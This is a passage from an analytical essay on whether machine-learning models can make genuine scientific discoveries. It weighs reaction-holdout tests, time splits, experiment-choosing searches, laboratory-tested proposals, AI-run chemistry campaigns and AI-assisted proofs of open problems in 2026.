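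- Predicting examples of the withheld class is what discovering it would require.
- A model that fails the test cannot make discoveries of that kind.

Concluding that a low score rules out discovery requires all of these premises, while concluding that a high score is a sign of inventiveness requires all but the last. Each premise is partly wrong, and the errors do not all favour the same conclusion.

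### Clues from later chemistry

Bradshaw and colleagues warn that a model can learn from chemistry discovered after the withheld reaction. This applies to the Suzuki coupling, which Suzuki and Miyaura published in 1979. A model with every Suzuki reaction withheld still learns from the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, a related palladium-catalyzed reaction that came 15 years later. It also learns from reactions that attach boron to aromatic rings, many of which chemists run only to make ingredients for Suzuki couplings. Suzuki and Miyaura had none of this chemistry to draw on. The model's 51% score on withheld Suzuki reactions is probably higher than a model trained on the chemistry of 1978 could have achieved.

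Defining a class in hindsight can also make the test harder than the original discovery was. Chemists had years of experience with aryl bromides before they learned to couple aryl chlorides, but a test that withholds the whole family removes the bromides too. To estimate the net effect of hindsight for one reaction type, a researcher could train one model on records from before the type was first published and another on the same number of records from all years, withholding the type from both. The difference between their scores would be a rough estimate, because other changes in chemistry would also affect it.

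A time split removes the later clues without anyone having to identify them. In *Modelling Chemical Reasoning to Predict Reactions*, Segler and Waller (2016) built a network from 8.2 million reactions published up to 2013, linking each reaction to the molecules that take part in it. Their program looks for chains of analogy in the network. If molecules 1 and 3 both react with molecule 2 at the same atoms of 2, they probably behave alike, so if molecule 3 also reacts with molecule 4, molecule 1 probably does too.

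They tested the program on reactions first published in 2014 or later, and it found the recorded product for 67.5% of an ordinary sample. They then discarded every reaction that a rule extracted from the earlier literature could explain, and sampled 13,000 of the rest. The program was right on 35% of these.

The program could not have learned from later chemistry, so the 35% is better evidence that it can predict future discoveries than a class-holdout score of the same size. But the count is generous, because the program usually proposed about three products per reaction and only one had to match. Some of the 13,000 reactions may also be familiar ones in unfamiliar surroundings, as with large retrosynthesis templates. Segler and Waller describe the program as recombining the known reactions of the two molecules.

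### Choosing what to mix

In a holdout test, the researcher gives the model the starting materials of a reaction that worked. Someone looking for a new reaction has to choose the starting materials, and most choices don't produce one. Bradshaw's team note in their conclusion that a practical discovery system would also need a way to choose which molecules to give the predictor.

In *Mechanism-Level Chemical Reaction Simulation with Electron Bookkeeping Transformer*, Cao, Luo and Coley (2026) paired each of 387 sets of starting materials with each of 315 sets of reagents, giving 121,905 mixtures. Their model, BOOKKEEPER, which works out reactions by moving one electron at a time between atoms, predicted a reaction in 10,575 of them. In 479 mixtures, or 0.4% of the total, the predicted reaction matched none of the templates behind the training data. Cao and colleagues specify that they call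 a reaction "new" only in this sense, and they did not test any of the 479 in a laboratory.

On the 12 reaction types that FlowER's developers withheld, the model averaged 56.9% before training on any examples of them and 80.1% after training on 32 examples of each. The 56.9% is not an estimate of how many of the 479 will work, because the holdout test included only mixtures that react, since chemists rarely publish those that don't. The 479 came from a pool in which most mixtures should do nothing.

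Segler and Waller's results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. They also tested their program on 36,000 plausible but wrong products, and it rejected 94% of them. Suppose that one untried mixture in 100 gives a new kind of reaction, and that the program's rates carry over to these mixtures. Among 1,000 mixtures, it would find three or four of the ten real reactions and wrongly propose about 59 others. A chemist testing its proposals would run about 18 experiments per discovery, compared with 100 if they chose mixtures at random. The program would be useful, but 94% of its proposals would be wrong. The review *Predictive chemistry* similarly notes that the rate of mistaken discoveries matters when deciding whether to credit an algorithm with a real one.

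In another respect, discovery is easier than the test, because a chemist can run a reaction and identify the product with instruments. The model only has to suggest a mixture worth trying. Trained without Heck reactions, Bradshaw's model rarely predicted the exact product, but it joined the right fragments in 42% of cases, and a chemist who tried those mixtures would have found the Heck reaction.

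### Searching instead of guessing

Meredig and colleagues' model badly underrated a cuprate after training on no cuprates, but they did not conclude that such models are useless for discovery. They pointed to *High-Dimensional Materials and Process Optimization using Data-driven Experimental Design* (Ling, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2017), which used the same kind of model to choose experiments one after another.

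Ling's team trained a random forest on the measured values of ten materials picked at random from a list. They used the forest to choose the next material, looked up its value, added it to the training data and retrained the forest, repeating these steps until they reached the best material on the list. The forest gave an uncertainty with each prediction, which allowed three ways of choosing the next material.

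| Candidate | Predicted critical temperature | Uncertainty | Chance of beating 30 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 K | 2 K | 16% |
| B | 25 K | 10 K | 31% |
| C | 15 K | 20 K | 23% |

A search that picks the candidate with the highest prediction tries A next. One that picks the candidate most likely to be an improvement tries B, and one that picks the candidate with the most uncertain prediction tries C.

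The next table gives the average number of measurements that each search needed to find the best material, over 30 runs. (Magnetocalorics are materials that heat up and cool down as a magnetic field changes.)

| List | Materials | Random order | Highest prediction | Best chance of improvement | Most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 546 | 273 | 98 | 73 | 52 |
| Thermoelectrics | 195 | 98 | 37 | 32 | 29 |
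| Magnetocalorics | 167 | 84 | 51 | 47 | 61 |
| Steels | 437 | 219 | 28 | 24 | 86 |

On the superconductors, the search did best when it ignored the model's predictions and chose materials for which the model's uncertainty was high. The best superconductor sits in a small group unlike the rest of the list, so a search that stays near its best finds so far takes longer to reach it. On the steels, where a few measurements were enough for an accurate model, choosing by uncertainty wasted effort.

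This works because cuprates are no longer an unseen class once the search has measured one of them. The "lookup table" effect that inflates scores on a random split then speeds up the search. A model that is very poor at predicting an unseen family can therefore still be a good guide to finding it.

It is much less clear that the method would have discovered the cuprates. The winning compound, which contains mercury, was on the list because people had already made it, and no list from 1985 would have included it. The ten starting materials may also have included a cuprate, which would happen in about 65% of runs if a tenth of the list were cuprates. Random order is also a weak baseline, since no physicist picks materials that way. Ling and colleagues argue that the list made their task harder, because researchers mostly measure promising materials and it held few obviously poor ones to skip.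 That is a fair defense of the comparison with random order, but it doesn't address the absence of the winning compound from any 1985 list.

### Proposals checked on paper

The most direct evidence comes from having models generate something new and checking it. Bort, Baskin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of novel chemical reactions by deep generative recurrent neural network*, trained a network to compress reactions into short lists of numbers and rebuild them. They then picked new lists from the region where Suzuki reactions lie, and the network turned these into 10,000 strings of text, of which 1,099 described valid reactions. Of those, 436 had a reaction centre (the atoms and bonds that change) that was absent from the training data. After filters for unbalanced or implausible chemistry, 31 reactions with 13 different new centres remained.

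The team found five of the 13 centres in SciFinder, a much larger database than the one they had trained on. They also calculated that nearly all the proposed reactions would release energy, but they call this weak evidence, since a reaction can release energy and still be far too slow to use. They concluded that the creativity of such networks is "rather limited", because the proposals were variations on known reactions.

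Checking proposed reactions against the literature introduces a selection effect. A match counts as a rediscovery, but a proposal without a match isn't evidence either way, because chemists may have tried it, failed and not published. A program that proposes widely enough will find some matches by luck. *Predicting Chemical Reaction Outcomes Based on Electron Movements Using Machine Learning* reports matches between Reactron's proposals and papers published from the 1960s to the 2020s, and these have the same weakness. Counting the matches produced by random combinations of the same groups and reagents would help estimate how many to expect by luck.

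### Proposals tried in the laboratory

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *From theory to experiment*, criticised Bort's study for its lack of experiments and ran some themselves. They trained a language-style model on nearly 9,000 Heck reactions and used it to generate more. Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-driven synthesis planning platform (PhotoCat) for photocatalysis*, did something similar for light-driven reactions. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* used a model to choose the catalyst, base and solvent for 11 pairs of molecules that had earlier failed to react.

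| Study | Proposals from the model | Left after people chose | Tried | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4,717 reactions | 2,253 | 8 | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 22 reactions | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| *Robust out-of-distribution prediction* | 44 sets of conditions | 44 | 44 | 27 |

Wang's eight successes came after three chemists had agreed that each reaction was feasible. The team then picked the eight based on how easy the ingredients were to get, and chose the reaction conditions themselves. Even eight successes in a random sample would be compatible with a true success rate of 69%, and these eight were not chosen at random. The reactions were new only in that the training set did not contain them, and one produced methyl cinnamate, a common flavouring.

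Xu's team dropped 17 of the 22 proposals because they closely resembled published reactions. Four of the remaining five worked, and the most interesting uses pyruvic acid and light to attach an acyl group to nitrobenzene. The textbook method, Friedel–Crafts acylation, works poorly on nitrobenzene because the nitro group makes the ring unreactive. Xu's model could propose this reaction only after training on light-driven reactions. An earlier version, trained on a million patent reactions but none from the new collection of light-driven reactions, predicted the right product for 0.46% of the reactions in that collection. Further training on the collection raised this to about 71%.

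In the Buchwald–Hartwig test, the model ranked 1,092 sets of conditions for each pair, and the team tried the top four. Of the 11 pairs, 10 gave a yield above 10%. Six of the pairs had failed only once before, so some would probably have worked under any other sensible conditions. Trying four random sets of conditions for each pair would show how much the model contributed.

These success rates measure the model and the chemists together, and the chemists' contribution could be large. A cleaner test would mix the model's proposals with some from chemists and have a laboratory test a random selection without knowing which were which. Teams whose proposals all failed are also less likely to publish, since they have much less to write up. *Molecular Machine Learning Approach to Enantioselective C–H Bond Activation Reactions* (Hoque, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes laboratory tests of generative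 models as rare.

### AI systems that run experiments

In 2026, AI systems began to run whole campaigns as well as propose reactions. The company Molecule.one connects general-purpose models to its own chemistry software, Maria, and to an automated laboratory that runs very small reactions. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, in one project with OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and Maria picked the research area, generated and rated proposals, and ran the experiments. The project improved the Chan–Lam coupling, the reaction that Su's team had withheld.

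The second project paired Maria with Google's Gemini 4, and InternetUA's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026) gives its timeline. On 2 October the researchers asked for a way to delete a nitrogen atom from a molecule so that a carbon–carbon bond joins two common fragments. The AI had an idea within three days. On 12 October it took half an hour to write a plan for 384 experiments, which chemists checked and corrected. The first results were disappointing because most of the experiments contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. An experiment without one of these ingredients worked. The chemists and the AI based the next round on it, and 37 of 96 attempts gave the product. By 1 November the team had confirmed that the process worked on a broad range of starting materials.

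A one-shot test would have ended with the disappointing first round. One informative result was enough to improve the search, as it was with the superconductors.

Accounts differ on how much of the work people did. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the partners described the work as done "near-autonomously". InternetUA says that the researchers set the goal and that the AI invented facts when it analysed papers. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, writes that the project would have failed without people, though the AI spared them much of the labour. The process joins an amine to an aldehyde by a standard method and removes the nitrogen in the same vessel. Chemists already knew how to do each step, and the advance is in making them work together. A company chose to announce these two successes, so they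 can't be used to calculate a success rate without the number of projects that led nowhere.

### The proofs of 2026

The answer to an open mathematics problem does not have to be withheld from training, because nobody has it. It cannot leak in through later work, and a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct. This makes the year's results on open problems the cleanest prospective evidence available, at least about solving problems that people have already posed.

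On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for one agent. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

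OMEGA's near-zero scores on problems that needed a new strategy gave no hint of this a year earlier. They came from small models, and the checking also matters. A system whose attempts each succeed 5% of the time will solve a problem within 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time, provided that something reliable picks out the successful one. In mathematics Lean does that at little cost. In chemistry each check takes a flask, which is one reason a low success rate hurts more there. (Repetition is no help if the rate is zero.)

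Famous proofs are a poor basis for estimating a success rate, since nobody announces the problems on which 10,000 agents found nothing. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful because the number of problems attempted is known. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. The share of full solutions is smaller, and the success rate depends on which problems were on the list. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so readers have to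 check the rest themselves.

The amount of human guidance varies. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The 372 results used one prompt per problem, with very little guidance beyond the choice of problems. In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. Scott Aaronson describes the result in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

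Checking a proof does not show whether its method was new, and the novelty of the Navier–Stokes method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed an approach that people had already found. If OpenAI is right, two groups reached it at about the same time, which usually happens when the necessary ideas are already known. Either way, the method was probably within reach of existing mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge went on to prove, with heavy use of AI, that the speeds can become infinite with no outside force, as Terence Tao recounts in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

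### Whether recombination counts

The sceptics' strongest argument is that a model scoring near zero on a withheld class would make its discoveries inside familiar classes, and that these successes fit that pattern. In chemistry, models found new examples of known reaction types, new conditions for them and new combinations of known steps. Segler and Waller say this about their own program, as does Bort's team, and *Predictive chemistry* calls unambiguously new mechanisms "exceedingly rare".

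Optimists can answer that people also make discoveries by recombining known methods. By 1979 chemists already had palladium and nickel couplings that used magnesium, zinc or tin, and the Suzuki coupling replaced these metals with boron. Suzuki shared a Nobel Prize for it. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis turns out to recombine known methods, the hard part will have been combining them, since the methods were available to every mathematician who failed to do so.

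The optimists have the stronger argument about what counts as a discovery. A standard that excluded recombination would exclude most of what chemists and mathematicians have found, and a low score on a withheld class is not evidence that a system cannot meet the ordinary standard. The sceptics are more convincing when they argue that the questions come from people. People posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, and according to InternetUA, people set the goal of deleting a nitrogen atom. The AI did choose the research area in the project with GPT-5.4, but the result was a better version of a coupling that chemists have used since 1998.
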